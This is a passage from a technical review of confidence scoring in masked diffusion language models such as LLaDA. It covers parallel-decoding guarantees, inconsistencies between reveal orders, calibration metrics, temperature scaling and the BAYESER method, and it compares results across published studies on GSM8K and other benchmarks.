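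The confidences also can't show which situation applies. If ten cells were independent and each had a 0.9 chance of being A, the confidences would be the same. Ten As would then be the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.349.

### When parallel and sequential decoding agree

Committing one token at a time is slow, so many decoders commit several whenever the model is confident enough. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-dLLM*, worked out when this is harmless. Suppose that each of $n$ tokens has a confidence above $1-\varepsilon$ in the same context. If

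$$(n+1)\,\varepsilon\le 1,$$

then the tokens that are most probable one by one also form the most probable combination.

The proof starts from the lower bound, which puts the combination's probability above $1-n\varepsilon$. Any other combination has a different token in at least one position. That token has a probability below $\varepsilon$, so the whole combination does too. The condition ensures that $1-n\varepsilon$ is at least $\varepsilon$, so the first combination is the most probable. The same comparison works after each token is committed, so a decoder that fills the positions one at a time, always with the most probable token, ends up with the same combination.

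With ten tokens, every confidence has to be above 10/11, or about 0.909. The cells in the example have a confidence of 0.9, which is slightly too low. Wu and colleagues show that the condition can't be relaxed, using an example with the same structure. In their example, each arrangement with one B has a probability slightly above $1/(n+1)$, and the arrangement without a B has a probability slightly below it.

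Agreement between the two ways of decoding does not mean the answer is likely to be correct. With ten confidences just above 0.909, the most probable combination may have a probability of only 0.09, so the best available guess would be wrong about 91% of the time.

Wu and colleagues mostly use a threshold, committing every token whose confidence is at least 0.9. When confidences are just above 0.9, the theorem covers up to nine tokens in a step. On GSM8K, LLaDA committed about three tokens a step under this rule, and its accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 79.3% when it committed one token a step.

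The theorem uses only the least confident token, while Kasa and colleagues use all the confidences. Their decoder compares a lower bound on the group's probability, $1-n(1-\bar c)$, with the most that any rival could have, $1-\min_i c_i$. It commits the largest group for which the first exceeds the second by a chosen margin. Suppose nine tokens are at 0.999 and one is at 0.90. The theorem doesn't apply, because $11\times0.1$ is more than 1. But the group has a probability of at least 0.891 and any rival at most 0.10, so the decoder can safely commit all ten.

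They also checked the bound on LLaDA-8B by decoding each group again from the same partly filled answer, one token at a time. The results were identical for 96.9% of the groups on GSM8K and 97.7% on MBPP, a collection of Python problems. When they sorted the groups into tenths by margin, the share of identical results never fell below the guaranteed minimum. This is good evidence that token confidence works for small groups, which here averaged three or four tokens. It doesn't show that the answers are true, because the comparison is with the model's own slower output, and over a few hundred tokens the same arithmetic gives no guarantee. Miscalibration also matters in practice, since only 0.46% of the groups on MBPP differed from one-at-a-time decoding under a more cautious rule that first subtracts 0.06 from every confidence. Confident tokens also clash on real tasks. In *Reliable Parallel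 Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that confidence alone does not determine a safe order for committing tokens.

### Token error and sequence error

The ten As differ from a valid answer in only one cell, yet the answer as a whole is impossible. Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, define separate error rates for these two levels. Let $q$ be the true language, $p$ the distribution of the texts that the model generates, and $\mathcal{L}_q$ the set of all sequences that are possible in the language. Then

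$$\mathrm{TER}(p)=2^{\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[-\frac{\log p(x)}{|x|}\right]},\qquad \mathrm{SER}(p)=1-\sum_{x\in\mathcal{L}_q}p(x).$$

The token error rate (TER) is perplexity, which measures how much probability the model gives to real text, per token, not the share of tokens that are wrong. The sequence error rate (SER) is the chance that the model generates a sequence the language doesn't allow. For the ten cells, $\mathcal{L}_q$ contains ten sequences, and the decoder that fills them all at once has an SER of 1. Mean token confidence is similar to TER because both average over tokens, whereas a contradiction counts toward SER.

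A low SER can require many more decoding steps than a low TER. Feng and colleagues prove that for languages in which each token depends only on a fixed number of preceding tokens, a well-trained masked diffusion model can get close to the best possible TER in a number of steps that doesn't grow with the length of the text. For a low SER, the number of steps may have to grow at least in proportion to the length. To prove this, they construct a language with 16 tokens in which a hidden state controls what can come next. If the number of steps is too small a fraction of the length, more than half of the generated sequences are invalid, however long the texts are. Their model reveals positions at random, so the proof doesn't rule out that confidence decoding does better.

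A diffusion model can produce text that looks good token by token with far fewer steps than it needs to make the whole text reliable. In experiments on artificial languages with sequences of up to 512 tokens, diffusion models needed about 64 steps to match the perplexity of autoregressive models. Even with 2,048 steps, they still produced some invalid sequences, while the autoregressive models produced none. On GSM8K, a 1.1-billion-parameter diffusion model wrote answers of about 30 tokens, and its accuracy dropped sharply when it used fewer steps than tokens.

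The error from parallel decoding depends on how strongly the tokens depend on one another. *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) derives an upper limit on this error. With a suitable schedule, the limit after $T$ steps is proportional to $1/T$ multiplied by the sum of the mutual information between each token and the rest, which measures how much the other tokens reveal about each one. This sum is zero for independent tokens and as high as it can be in the ten-cell example, because any nine cells determine the tenth.

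### Why the reveal order matters

One might hope to avoid all these problems by committing one token at a time. With an ideal model, that would work. By the chain rule, the product of the commit-time confidences would be the exact probability of the answer, in whatever order the decoder revealed the tokens. For two tokens,

$$p(x_1,x_2)=p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)=p(x_2)\,p(x_1\mid x_2).$$

A masked model outputs these four factors separately, so the two products need not be equal. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives a toy case with two positions that can each be "yes" or "no". The second position is "yes" with probability 0.9, and given that, the first is "yes" with probability 0.9, so "yes, yes" has a probability of 0.81. In the other order, both factors are 0.1, so "yes, yes" has a probability of 0.01, and no joint distribution is consistent with both results.

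Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain why such conflicts can occur by counting free numbers. With $V$ possible tokens and $L$ positions, a joint distribution has $V^L-1$ free numbers. A left-to-right model supplies that many, while a masked model supplies $L(V^L-V^{L-1})$ from single-mask inputs alone. In the toy case, the masked model supplies four numbers, although three are enough to determine the joint distribution. The four would agree if training were perfect, but with real training they may not.

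They found such conflicts in several masked models that predate LLaDA. With UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, two ways of masking the same multiple-choice question from MMLU led to different answers 14% of the time on average. In RoBERTa, a conditional probability they calculated from seven others typically differed from the model's own value by more than a factor of two. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) concludes that masked models are, strictly speaking, not language models, because they don't explicitly define a distribution over texts.

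Yao (2026), in *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, measured the effect in a masked diffusion model, LLaDA-2.1-mini. Yao gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 1,000 web texts and had it score the next 128. Yao revealed these 128 tokens one at a time, recording the probability the model gave each true token just before revealing it. Only the reveal order within each block of 32 tokens changed between runs. Some orders were simple, such as left to right, right to left and random. Others depended on the true text, such as revealing the token with the highest or lowest probability first.

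A coherent model would give a text the same total log-likelihood in every token order. The average log-likelihood was −3.00 nats per token from left to right and −3.49 when the least probable token came first (a nat is a unit of natural logarithms). Over 128 tokens, this gap of 0.49 adds up to about 63 nats, so the model's probability for the same text changes by a factor of roughly $10^{27}$.

The comparison includes an order that no decoder would use. The totals were nearly identical when tokens were taken from left to right and when the most probable token came first. When the model generates its own text, confidence decoding also stays close to the left-to-right order (a rank correlation of 0.89 in the first block), so two sensible decoders may differ by much less than 0.49 nats. But Yao never changed the order of the blocks, and the result comes from a single model. Wu and colleagues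 conceded that their theorem assumes a coherent joint distribution, which real models only approximate. The approximation is good enough to predict what happens to a few tokens in one step, but the discrepancies accumulate over a whole answer.

Even if the model were coherent, the product of the token confidences would not be a good measure of correctness, because it would be the probability of one exact wording. On CMath, a set of Chinese primary-school problems, LLaDA-2.1-mini with confidence decoding produced answers that averaged 513 tokens, with an average log confidence of −0.112 per token. An answer with exactly these values has a product of about $10^{-25}$, but 90% of the answers were right. Most of the uncertainty must have been about how to word the solution.

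### Even and uneven confidence

Yao argues that it matters how evenly confidence is spread over the steps to an answer, and that the mean doesn't show this.

| Path | Confidences | Product | Mean | Variance of log confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Uneven | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

Suppose that at each step all the remaining probability belongs to one other token. A decoder that always picks the most probable token then recovers all four tokens on the even path, but on the uneven path it fails at the last step, where the other token has probability 0.72. The uneven path still has the higher mean, because for any fixed product the arithmetic mean is lowest when the confidences are equal.

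The uniform-spreading theorem generalises this. Let $q_t$ be the probability of the target token at step $t$, and let $f(q_t)$ be the chance that the decoder picks it. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The product of all the $q_t$ is fixed at some value $P$.
- The chance of success at a step depends only on $q_t$.
- The random noise in different steps is independent, so the chance $A$ of recovering the whole target is the product of the $f(q_t)$.
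- The function $g(y)=\log f(e^y)$ is strictly concave, which means that its graph always bends downwards.

Then $A$ is highest when every $q_t$ equals $P^{1/n}$, and only then. The proof is one application of Jensen's inequality: for a concave function, the average of $g(y_t)$ is at most $g$ of the average, where $y_t=\log q_t$. For profiles that are nearly even, the loss is proportional to the variance:

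$$\log A\approx n\,g(\bar y)-\frac{n}{2}\,\bigl|g''(\bar y)\bigr|\,\mathrm{Var}(\log q_t)$$

To justify the concavity, Yao models each step as a choice between the target and a single alternative, with normally distributed noise added to both log probabilities. The function is then concave if the noise is not too large.

These assumptions are fairly strong. Ordinary greedy decoding has no noise, and the order experiment shows that the product isn't fixed in the trained model. Yao acknowledges the second point and treats the fixed product as a simplified case. The theorem is also about recovering a given target, which may contain a contradiction. A greedily generated answer has no separate target, and each of its tokens was the most probable one at its step. At most, the theorem is a reason to think that variance might be informative for such an answer.

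Yao tested this by running LLaDA-2.1-mini on four benchmarks in four reveal orders, which gave 94,852 graded answers. Right answers had a lower average variance than wrong ones in all 16 combinations of benchmark and order. The link was mostly weak, with rank correlations between variance and correctness ranging from −0.06 to −0.39. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level in two of the four orders.

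Yao also split each benchmark's answers at the median average log confidence and at the median of its variance. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in each group.

| Group | HellaSwag | CMath | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High mean, low variance | 84.7 | 92.7 | 62.3 | 77.9 |
| High mean, high variance | 83.7 | 89.6 | 60.7 | 72.1 |
| Low mean, low variance | 77.3 | 94.1 | 34.4 | 64.7 |
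| Low mean, high variance | 73.5 | 77.0 | 22.7 | 67.3 |

The CMath column is the best evidence for reporting both the mean and the variance. Answers with a low mean and low variance were right more often than answers with a high mean and high variance. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the mean matters far more than the variance. Among the IFEval answers with a low mean, those with high variance did slightly better than those with low variance, although Yao writes that low variance is never worse at a similar mean. The table also pools all four orders. The random order has the highest variance and the lowest accuracy on every benchmark, so some of the differences reflect the order and not the individual answer.

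The variance can be reported beside the mean without extra model calls. But Yao tested only decoders that commit one token per step, and the variance can mislead when a decoder commits several at once. In the ten-cell example, filling every cell at once gives an impossible answer, with a confidence of 0.9 in each cell and a variance of 0. Filling the cells one at a time gives a lower mean and a variance of 0.035.

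## How well does the score separate right answers from wrong ones?

The best published result for mean token confidence comes from Li and colleagues, who scored LLaDA-8B's answers to the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set. Right answers scored higher than wrong ones in 83% of comparisons. But the scores were far too high to be treated as probabilities, averaging about 0.94 when only 63% of the answers were right. They call this mix of good ranking and bad calibration the "calibration paradox". Other researchers have found much weaker ranking with the same model.

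### LLaDA against two autoregressive models

Li and colleagues compared LLaDA-8B-Instruct with two autoregressive models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The maths prompts asked for step-by-step solutions of up to 512 tokens (256 for SVAMP), and every model decoded greedily. LLaDA's score was the final-pass score, computed after 128 generation steps with the whole answer as context. The autoregressive models' scores used each token's probability when it was written, based only on the text before it.

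Each cell gives accuracy (%), ECE (%) and AUROC. GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K with larger numbers.

| Benchmark | LLaDA-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.9 / 31.2 / 0.826 | 79.8 / 11.7 / 0.611 | 82.2 / 9.0 / 0.737 |
| SVAMP | 86.2 / 10.8 / 0.680 | 83.1 / 10.2 / 0.560 | 84.3 / 7.1 / 0.790 |
| MATH500 | 15.6 / 73.5 / 0.836 | 46.8 / 49.6 / 0.549 | 56.8 / 33.9 / 0.576 |
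| GSM-Hard | 24.8 / 68.2 / 0.690 | 52.4 / 41.9 / 0.671 | 32.1 / 57.8 / 0.691 |

On GSM8K, LLaDA's AUROC is 0.215 higher than Qwen's (95% confidence interval 0.170 to 0.259). Llama comes closer, with an AUROC of 0.737 on GSM8K, and it beats LLaDA on SVAMP and matches it on GSM-Hard. LLaDA clearly leads both models only on GSM8K and MATH500, and it solved just 78 of the 500 MATH500 problems. Because the two autoregressive models, Qwen and Llama, differ so much from each other, comparing these three models can't show that diffusion itself produces the better ranking.

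The signal also weakens outside maths. On TriviaQA's trivia questions, LLaDA's AUROC was 0.533, close to guessing. On three logic tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, its confidence scores averaged between 97% and 99% and had almost no correlation with correctness. However, its accuracy on one of these tasks was 0%, which suggests a fault in how the program extracted the answers.

The ECE figures mostly reflect accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. This seems to be the case here, since Li and colleagues got the same ECE on GSM8K with 10, 15 and 30 bins. Adding accuracy and ECE then gives a mean confidence of about 94.1% for LLaDA and 91.5% for Qwen. So of the 19.5-point difference between their ECEs, 16.9 points come from Qwen solving more problems and only 2.6 from LLaDA being more confident. Combining LLaDA's mean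 confidence with the reported 9.7-point gap between its right and wrong answers gives a mean score of about 0.98 for right answers and 0.88 for wrong ones. Qwen's gap was only 1.3 points.

Li and colleagues also tested newer relatives of LLaDA-8B on 200 GSM8K problems. AUROC was 0.798 for LLaDA2.0-mini, 0.824 for a variant with additional training (CAP), and 0.839 for a fine-tuned LLaDA-8B. The score therefore ranks answers well with more than one set of weights, although only 140 problems were left for testing, so each AUROC is uncertain by several hundredths. The models' ECEs were 70.0%, 74.8% and 48.1%, respectively. An ECE of 70% requires either very few right answers or very low confidence, and Li and colleagues do not report the accuracy needed to tell which. Calibration is also bad outside maths. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026)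 reports typical ECEs of 40% to 70% for LLaDA-8B's raw scores when it assigns labels to texts.

### Harder problems, same confidence

To see how the score behaves on harder problems, Li and colleagues counted the arithmetic signs in each GSM8K reference solution. The count is a crude measure of difficulty because it misses operations written out in words. In the table, mean confidence is the sum of accuracy and ECE, and the last column is the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness.

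| Operations | Problems | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 279 | 72.4 | 21.8 | 94.2 | 0.50 |
| 5–7 | 414 | 66.7 | 28.1 | 94.8 | 0.40 |
| 8–10 | 355 | 59.4 | 34.1 | 93.5 | 0.38 |
| 11 or more | 271 | 52.0 | 41.7 | 93.7 | 0.34 |

From the lowest to the highest of MATH500's five difficulty levels, accuracy falls by 20 points while confidence hardly changes. Expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 63.4% to 81.3%, with a slight dip at the second level.

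Mean token confidence can easily stay the same as solutions get longer, even though longer solutions have more places to go wrong. If the model is equally sure of each token, a solution with eleven operations gets the same mean as one with four. A measure of whether the whole derivation is consistent should fall as derivations get longer and fail more often. Within each group, however, answers with higher scores are still more likely to be right, so the mean does carry information about individual answers.

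### How temperature scaling works

Scores that are too high but in a useful order are easy to adjust. The standard method is temperature scaling, which uses a single number $T$, the temperature, to convert a score $c$ into a new score:

$$\tilde c=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose an answer scores 0.98 and the temperature is 2.45.

1. Turn the score into odds, $0.98/0.02=49$, and take the natural logarithm, which is 3.89.
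2. Divide by the temperature: $3.89/2.45=1.59$.
3. Turn the result back into a probability. The new odds are $e^{1.59}=4.90$, and $4.90/5.90=0.83$.

The answer's score drops from 0.98 to 0.83. A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes scores away from it. To choose $T$, one finds the value that makes the marks on a set of answers already marked right or wrong most probable. Li and colleagues chose $T$ using 30% of each benchmark and tested the result on the other 70%.

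They also tried a version with several temperatures, called difficulty-aware temperature scaling. It sorts the answers by raw score into five equal groups and fits a temperature to each group. Despite its name, it needs no information about difficulty other than the score. They published the temperatures for one split of GSM8K, and the last two columns show how these change one example score in each group.

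| Raw score | Temperature | Example | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.957 | 10.00 | 0.940 | 0.57 |
| 0.957 to 0.971 | 7.65 | 0.965 | 0.61 |
| 0.971 to 0.979 | 3.20 | 0.975 | 0.76 |
| 0.979 to 0.985 | 2.45 | 0.980 | 0.83 |
| Above 0.985 | 2.45 | 0.990 | 0.87 |

Four-fifths of the answers have a raw score above 0.957, so the useful differences are in the second and third decimal places. A reader who sees "0.94" and "0.98" would probably not guess how much the difference matters.

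### What recalibration can fix

On the held-out GSM8K problems, a single temperature cut LLaDA's ECE from 31.0% to 12.1%, and five temperatures cut it to 10.1%. LLaDA was still worse calibrated than Qwen, whose ECE fell from 11.7% to 2.3% with a single temperature. LLaDA's Brier score also fell, from 0.299 to 0.212. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Always predicting 0.629, the model's accuracy, would give 0.233, so the raw score is a worse forecast than that constant and the rescaled score is slightly better.

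Temperature scaling does less for tasks that the model usually fails. It divides the logarithm of the odds by a positive number, which can't change the sign, so a score above 0.5 stays above 0.5. On MATH500, where 84% of LLaDA's answers were wrong, a single temperature lowered the ECE only from 73.7% to 42.5%. On GSM-Hard, the ECE fell from 67.6% to 33.2%. Methods that replace a score with the observed accuracy of similar answers don't have this limit. Li and colleagues tried two of them on GSM8K and got an ECE close to zero, but they seem to have fitted and tested the methods on the same problems, which makes a low ECE almost automatic.

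Recalibration can't improve a poor ranking. A single temperature keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. Several temperatures can make answers from neighbouring groups swap places, but with five groups this almost never happened for LLaDA. With ten groups, about 6% of pairs swapped, and the AUROC dropped by 0.008.

In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) added typos to GSM8K prompts by swapping characters. LLaDA's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 37.3%, but its mean score only fell from 0.988 to 0.982, and its AUROC dropped from 0.666 to 0.575. Temperature scaling then reduced the ECE from 61.0% to 13.3% but left the AUROC at 0.575. The rescaled scores can therefore be used to estimate roughly how many answers are right, but they are of very little help in identifying which ones, because the ranking has not improved.

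A temperature also depends on the mix of problems used to fit it. Li and colleagues divided GSM8K into easier and harder problems, fitted a temperature on one part and applied it to the other. For LLaDA, this lowered the ECE from 37.4% to 17.5% on the harder problems and from 25.6% to 18.0% on the easier ones. Using five temperatures lowered it further, to 13.5% and 15.8%, but also reduced the AUROC on the easier problems from 0.862 to 0.842. For Qwen, a temperature fitted on the harder problems raised the ECE on the easier ones from 5.5% to 12.2%, because it corrected for more overconfidence than Qwen had on those problems. A score recalibrated for one kind of question therefore needs to be checked again before it is used on another.

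### Which confidence, and which average?

Li and colleagues compared the final-pass score with several scores taken during denoising. To get the denoising scores, they recorded the mean token probability over the positions that were unmasked at each step, then used the mean from one step or averaged the means from several.

| Score on GSM8K | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Final pass | 0.826 |
| Last denoising step only | 0.547 |
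| Mean over all 128 steps | 0.724 |
| Mean over the last 8 steps | 0.731 |
| Mean over the last 32 steps | 0.761 |

The denoising scores were almost constant, with a mean of about 0.999, so they left little variation for ranking answers. Single steps became more informative later in generation, with AUROC averaging 0.519 over the first third of the steps and 0.593 over the last third. None of these scores is the commit-time score, so the comparison doesn't show that the final pass beats it.

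The result for the last step is strange because the model fills only about four positions per step, so its input at that point is nearly the same as in the final pass. A few more visible tokens can hardly explain a jump from 0.547 to 0.826. The two scores may cover different positions, or they may differ in how the program records tokens that it has already fixed. Until someone finds the cause, this comparison is weak evidence that the final pass does better because its input includes the whole solution.

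The choice of average mattered less. For LLaDA, the arithmetic mean did only slightly better than the geometric mean, and for Qwen the two were practically equal, at 0.611 and 0.614. The geometric mean of Qwen's last eight tokens gave about 0.49, no better than guessing.

### Answering only when confident

A confidence score can be used to decide which questions to answer and which to decline. To measure how well this works, one discards the least confident answers first, as with PRR, but plots the error rate of those that remain. The area under this curve is the average of those error rates. Discarding answers in random order would give an area equal to the model's overall error rate, which on GSM8K is 0.371 for LLaDA and 0.202 for Qwen.

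Li and colleagues found an area of 0.176 for LLaDA and 0.144 for Qwen. LLaDA's score more than halves its average error, while Qwen's reduces it by less than a third. Qwen's area is still lower because it makes far fewer errors to begin with. Qwen is therefore the better of the two for selective answering, even though its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well. Temperature scaling did not change either area.

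### Why did a similar score do much worse?

Zhong and colleagues also scored LLaDA's answers with a final pass. On GSM8K, their DiSE score had an AUROC between 0.633 and 0.658 when it covered only the last ten tokens. The whole-answer version, which is closest to the score in *The Confidence Paradox*, had AUROCs of 0.597, 0.585 and 0.560 with room for 128, 256 and 512 tokens. The very similar score in *The Confidence Paradox* had an AUROC of 0.826 at 512 tokens, for the same model and benchmark.

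| | Score | Answers | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Final pass, arithmetic mean | One per question | 62.9 | 0.826 |
| Yadav and colleagues | Commit-time, geometric mean | One per question | 56.0 | 0.666 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Final pass, mean logarithm | Five per question | 68.0–79.2 | 0.560–0.597 |

Using logarithms explains very little, because switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean lowered the AUROC by only about 0.015 in the first study. A more promising explanation is which answers the researchers compared. For example, a model might answer an easy question and a hard question five times each. It gets the easy one right four times, and all five answers score 0.98. It gets the hard one right once, and all five answers score 0.94. Over all ten answers, the AUROC is 0.80. For each question separately it is 0.5, because the score doesn't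 distinguish between answers to the same question. With one answer per question, as in *The Confidence Paradox*, a score can do well just by being lower on hard questions.

Zhong and colleagues describe their AUROC as a test of telling apart several answers to each question, but it isn't clear whether they computed it question by question or over all the answers together. They also used the score to pick the best of five answers to the same question. With 512 tokens of space, picking by the whole-answer score raised accuracy on GSM8K from 79.2% to 79.5%, compared with 83.0% when they used only the last ten tokens. With 128 tokens, the whole-answer score raised accuracy from 68.0% to 71.9%. So at 512 tokens, the length that Li and colleagues used, the whole-answer score was almost no help in picking the right answer from five attempts.

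There is some evidence that question difficulty contributes to the ranking across questions. In the typo experiments, Yadav and colleagues trained a simple classifier on LLaDA's internal activations for the question alone, and it predicted whether the model would succeed with an AUROC of 0.647. When they compared single answers to different questions, the confidence score reached only 0.666 on clean prompts. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation. In the study by Li and colleagues, the score's AUROC was still 0.777 among the harder problems and 0.862 among the easier ones, so differences in the number of operations account for little of the ranking.

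Answer length doesn't explain much either. When Li and colleagues divided the answers into three groups by length, LLaDA's AUROC was 0.852 for the shortest, 0.762 for the middle group and 0.811 for the longest. In the DiSE results, increasing the space for an answer from 128 to 512 tokens lowered the whole-answer AUROC by only 0.037. Some of that drop may come from the end-of-text tokens that fill the unused space, since Zhong and colleagues found that a related version of their score did worse when it counted these tokens.

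To get five different answers to a question, a model has to choose some of its tokens at random. An unusual but harmless word then lowers the score of a right answer, which would make the score worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Nobody seems to have compared the scores of greedy and sampled answers from LLaDA, so the size of the effect is unknown.

That leaves the low accuracy in the first study. LLaDA solved 62.9% of GSM8K there, but 79.2% in the DiSE study with the same generation length of 512 tokens. On MATH500 it solved 15.6%, compared with 36.8%. Accuracy doesn't affect AUROC directly, but the kind of error does. Li and colleagues had LLaDA commit about four tokens per step, and Zhong and colleagues two. Committing more tokens at once makes them more likely to conflict. If that produced some garbled solutions, they would have scored low on almost any measure of fluency.

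The published numbers are compatible with this. Four-fifths of the raw scores are between 0.957 and 1, and the overall mean is about 0.94, so the lowest fifth must average roughly 0.80. That is very low for an average over a whole solution. If every answer in that fifth were wrong and the score didn't separate right from wrong among the rest, the AUROC would already be 0.77. At least one of LLaDA's outputs also fit 510 words into 512 tokens, which is hard to do with normal sentences. None of this proves that the text was garbled, and finding out would require reading the lowest-scoring answers.

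Low accuracy alone doesn't produce a high AUROC, however. In the experiments by Yadav and colleagues, LLaDA was right even less often, yet its AUROC was only 0.666. They attribute the difference to a smaller generation budget and a different way of computing the score. Their results for autoregressive models support this explanation. Those AUROCs nearly match the earlier ones (0.624 compared with 0.611 for Qwen, and 0.741 for Llama 3 compared with 0.737 for Llama 3.1), so the questions and grading are unlikely to have caused the difference.

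A combination of factors probably explains the highest AUROC. The study that reported it compared answers to different questions, used greedy decoding and may have included many badly broken answers, all of which make ranking easier. An experiment could settle this by generating answers at two speeds and computing both scores on the same answers, within and across questions. Until then, 0.826 looks like the upper end of what to expect from LLaDA on GSM8K. For a model run at a slower, more accurate setting, 0.6 to 0.7 is a safer guess.

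The confusion comes partly from how papers report their confidence scores. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) examines earlier papers on other language models and finds that some give no rule for combining the probabilities of several tokens.

### Calibrating confidence during decoding

Temperature scaling changes the score after the answer is complete. *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (Jiang and Park, 2026) presents BAYESER, a method meant to improve the probabilities while the model is still generating the answer. BAYESER treats a prediction as less certain if small changes to the model's weights would alter it.

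The preparation uses training problems to estimate how far some weights in the last few layers could move before the model's predictions changed much. The result is a normal distribution centred on the original weights. Decoding then repeats the following steps:

1. Draw ten sets of weights from the distribution and run the model with each of them.
2. At every masked position, average the ten probabilities of each candidate token, $\bar p(v)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{s=1}^{10}p_s(v)$.
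3. Compute the entropy of these averages, $H=-\sum_v \bar p(v)\log\bar p(v)$, which is low when one token clearly dominates.
4. Count the positions where the best token's average probability is above a threshold of 0.85 or 0.9. Commit that many positions, or one if there are none, starting with the lowest entropy.

If nine of the ten versions give "26" a probability of 0.95 and one gives it 0.15, the average is 0.87, and the model would treat this token as less settled than one that gets 0.95 from every version. The score for the whole answer is the geometric mean of its tokens' average probabilities, each taken when the token is committed.

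The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) with accuracy in brackets, both in percent. The "Threshold" column gives results for ordinary confidence decoding with a threshold. "Plain entropy" ranks the positions by entropy but uses only the original weights. For Dream, the BAYESER figures come from the settings with the best calibration.

| | Threshold | Plain entropy | BAYESER |
|---|---|---|---|
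| Dream-7B, GSM8K | 10.0 (76.2) | 7.1 (78.2) | 6.5 (76.9) |
| Dream-7B, MATH500 | 45.5 (42.4) | 46.3 (40.0) | 42.7 (43.5) |
| Dream-7B, Countdown | 66.5 (18.9) | 60.1 (23.9) | 25.7 (27.8) |
| LLaDA-8B, GSM8K | 17.5 (76.1) | 17.1 (75.5) | 16.7 (75.9) |
| LLaDA-8B, MATH500 | 53.7 (38.0) | 52.1 (38.2) | 54.6 (35.4) |
| LLaDA-8B, Countdown | 53.7 (35.1) | 54.1 (29.7) | 54.1 (28.8) |

For Dream on GSM8K, plain entropy provides most of the improvement without averaging over weights, but on Countdown the averaging makes a large difference. For LLaDA, the method barely changes calibration on these three tasks and lowers accuracy on two of them. It does somewhat better on programming problems, reducing LLaDA's ECE on MBPP from 47.6% to 43.6%.

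Before any correction, LLaDA's ECE on GSM8K was 17.5%, compared with 31.2% in the study by Li and colleagues. Its accuracy was 76.1%, so its mean confidence was again about 94%. The ECE was lower because the model got more answers right at about the same confidence.

Letting the weights vary more tends to lower the averaged probabilities, which reduces overconfidence but also makes the model less accurate. On 128 programming problems, one such change lowered Dream's ECE from 26.9% to 5.0% and its accuracy from 58.6% to 46.1%. The extra model runs also take time. On HumanEval, another set of programming problems, the evaluation took 13.4 minutes with ordinary decoding, 17 to 22 minutes when only the last layer varied, and up to 53 minutes when four layers did.

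Jiang and Park caution that a low ECE over a whole solution doesn't show that every sentence in it is correct, because they too judge an answer only by its final result. They report no AUROC, so it is unclear whether BAYESER helps tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, which reflects ranking as well as calibration, gives little reason to think it does for Dream on GSM8K. The score was 0.175 with ordinary decoding, 0.170 with the best-calibrated BAYESER setting and 0.164 with plain entropy.

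## Does the score track consistency, or something else?

Li and colleagues think LLaDA's final-pass score is lower when one part of a written solution contradicts the steps or quantities around it. They call this sensitivity "structural consistency". It would explain how the score can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. Solutions with contradictions would score lower, but a wrong solution without any would still score high.

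Their argument has four premises:

- The final pass gives the model the whole solution as context, so the score can respond to a clash between any two parts.
- Confidence falls sharply when a number contradicts the numbers around it, and much less when a statement is merely false.
- The score ranks answers well on tasks where a wrong answer has to break some internal constraint, and badly where a wrong answer can still read fluently.
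- The ranking improves late in generation, when the parts of the answer have to fit together.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that contradictions lower mean token confidence enough to account for the difference between right and wrong answers. The paper offers structural consistency as a useful description and makes no causal claim about the denoising process.

### False sums and false facts

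To test how the score responds to errors, Li and colleagues made pairs of equations that differ only in the result, such as 23 + 45 = 68 and 23 + 45 = 72. They compared the average probability of the tokens in the result. For facts, they replaced correct answers to trivia questions with wrong ones, for example by putting Yale in Boston instead of New Haven. The table gives average confidence in percent.

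| Test | Model | Pairs | True version | False version | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | LLaDA-8B | 100 | 98.8 | 70.6 | 28.2 | 1.000 |
| Sums | LLaDA-8B | 500 | 98.7 | 73.1 | 25.6 | 0.996 |
| Sums | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 97.1 | 56.8 | 40.3 | 1.000 |
| Sums | Qwen2.5-7B | 500 | 97.8 | 57.3 | 40.5 | 1.000 |
| Facts | LLaDA-8B | 100 | 89.0 | 85.6 | 3.4 | 0.603 |
| Facts | LLaDA-8B | 500 | 88.8 | 86.6 | 2.2 | 0.571 |
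| Facts | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 30.3 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 0.702 |
| Facts | Qwen2.5-7B | 500 | 31.3 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 0.734 |

LLaDA clearly reacts to false sums, and the result holds with 500 pairs. But Qwen, which processes text from left to right, reacts more strongly, so detecting a false sum doesn't require context on both sides. LLaDA is distinctive in how much more it reacts to false sums than to false facts. With 500 pairs, its gap for sums is almost 12 times its gap for facts, while Qwen's gap for sums is only a little over twice its gap for facts.

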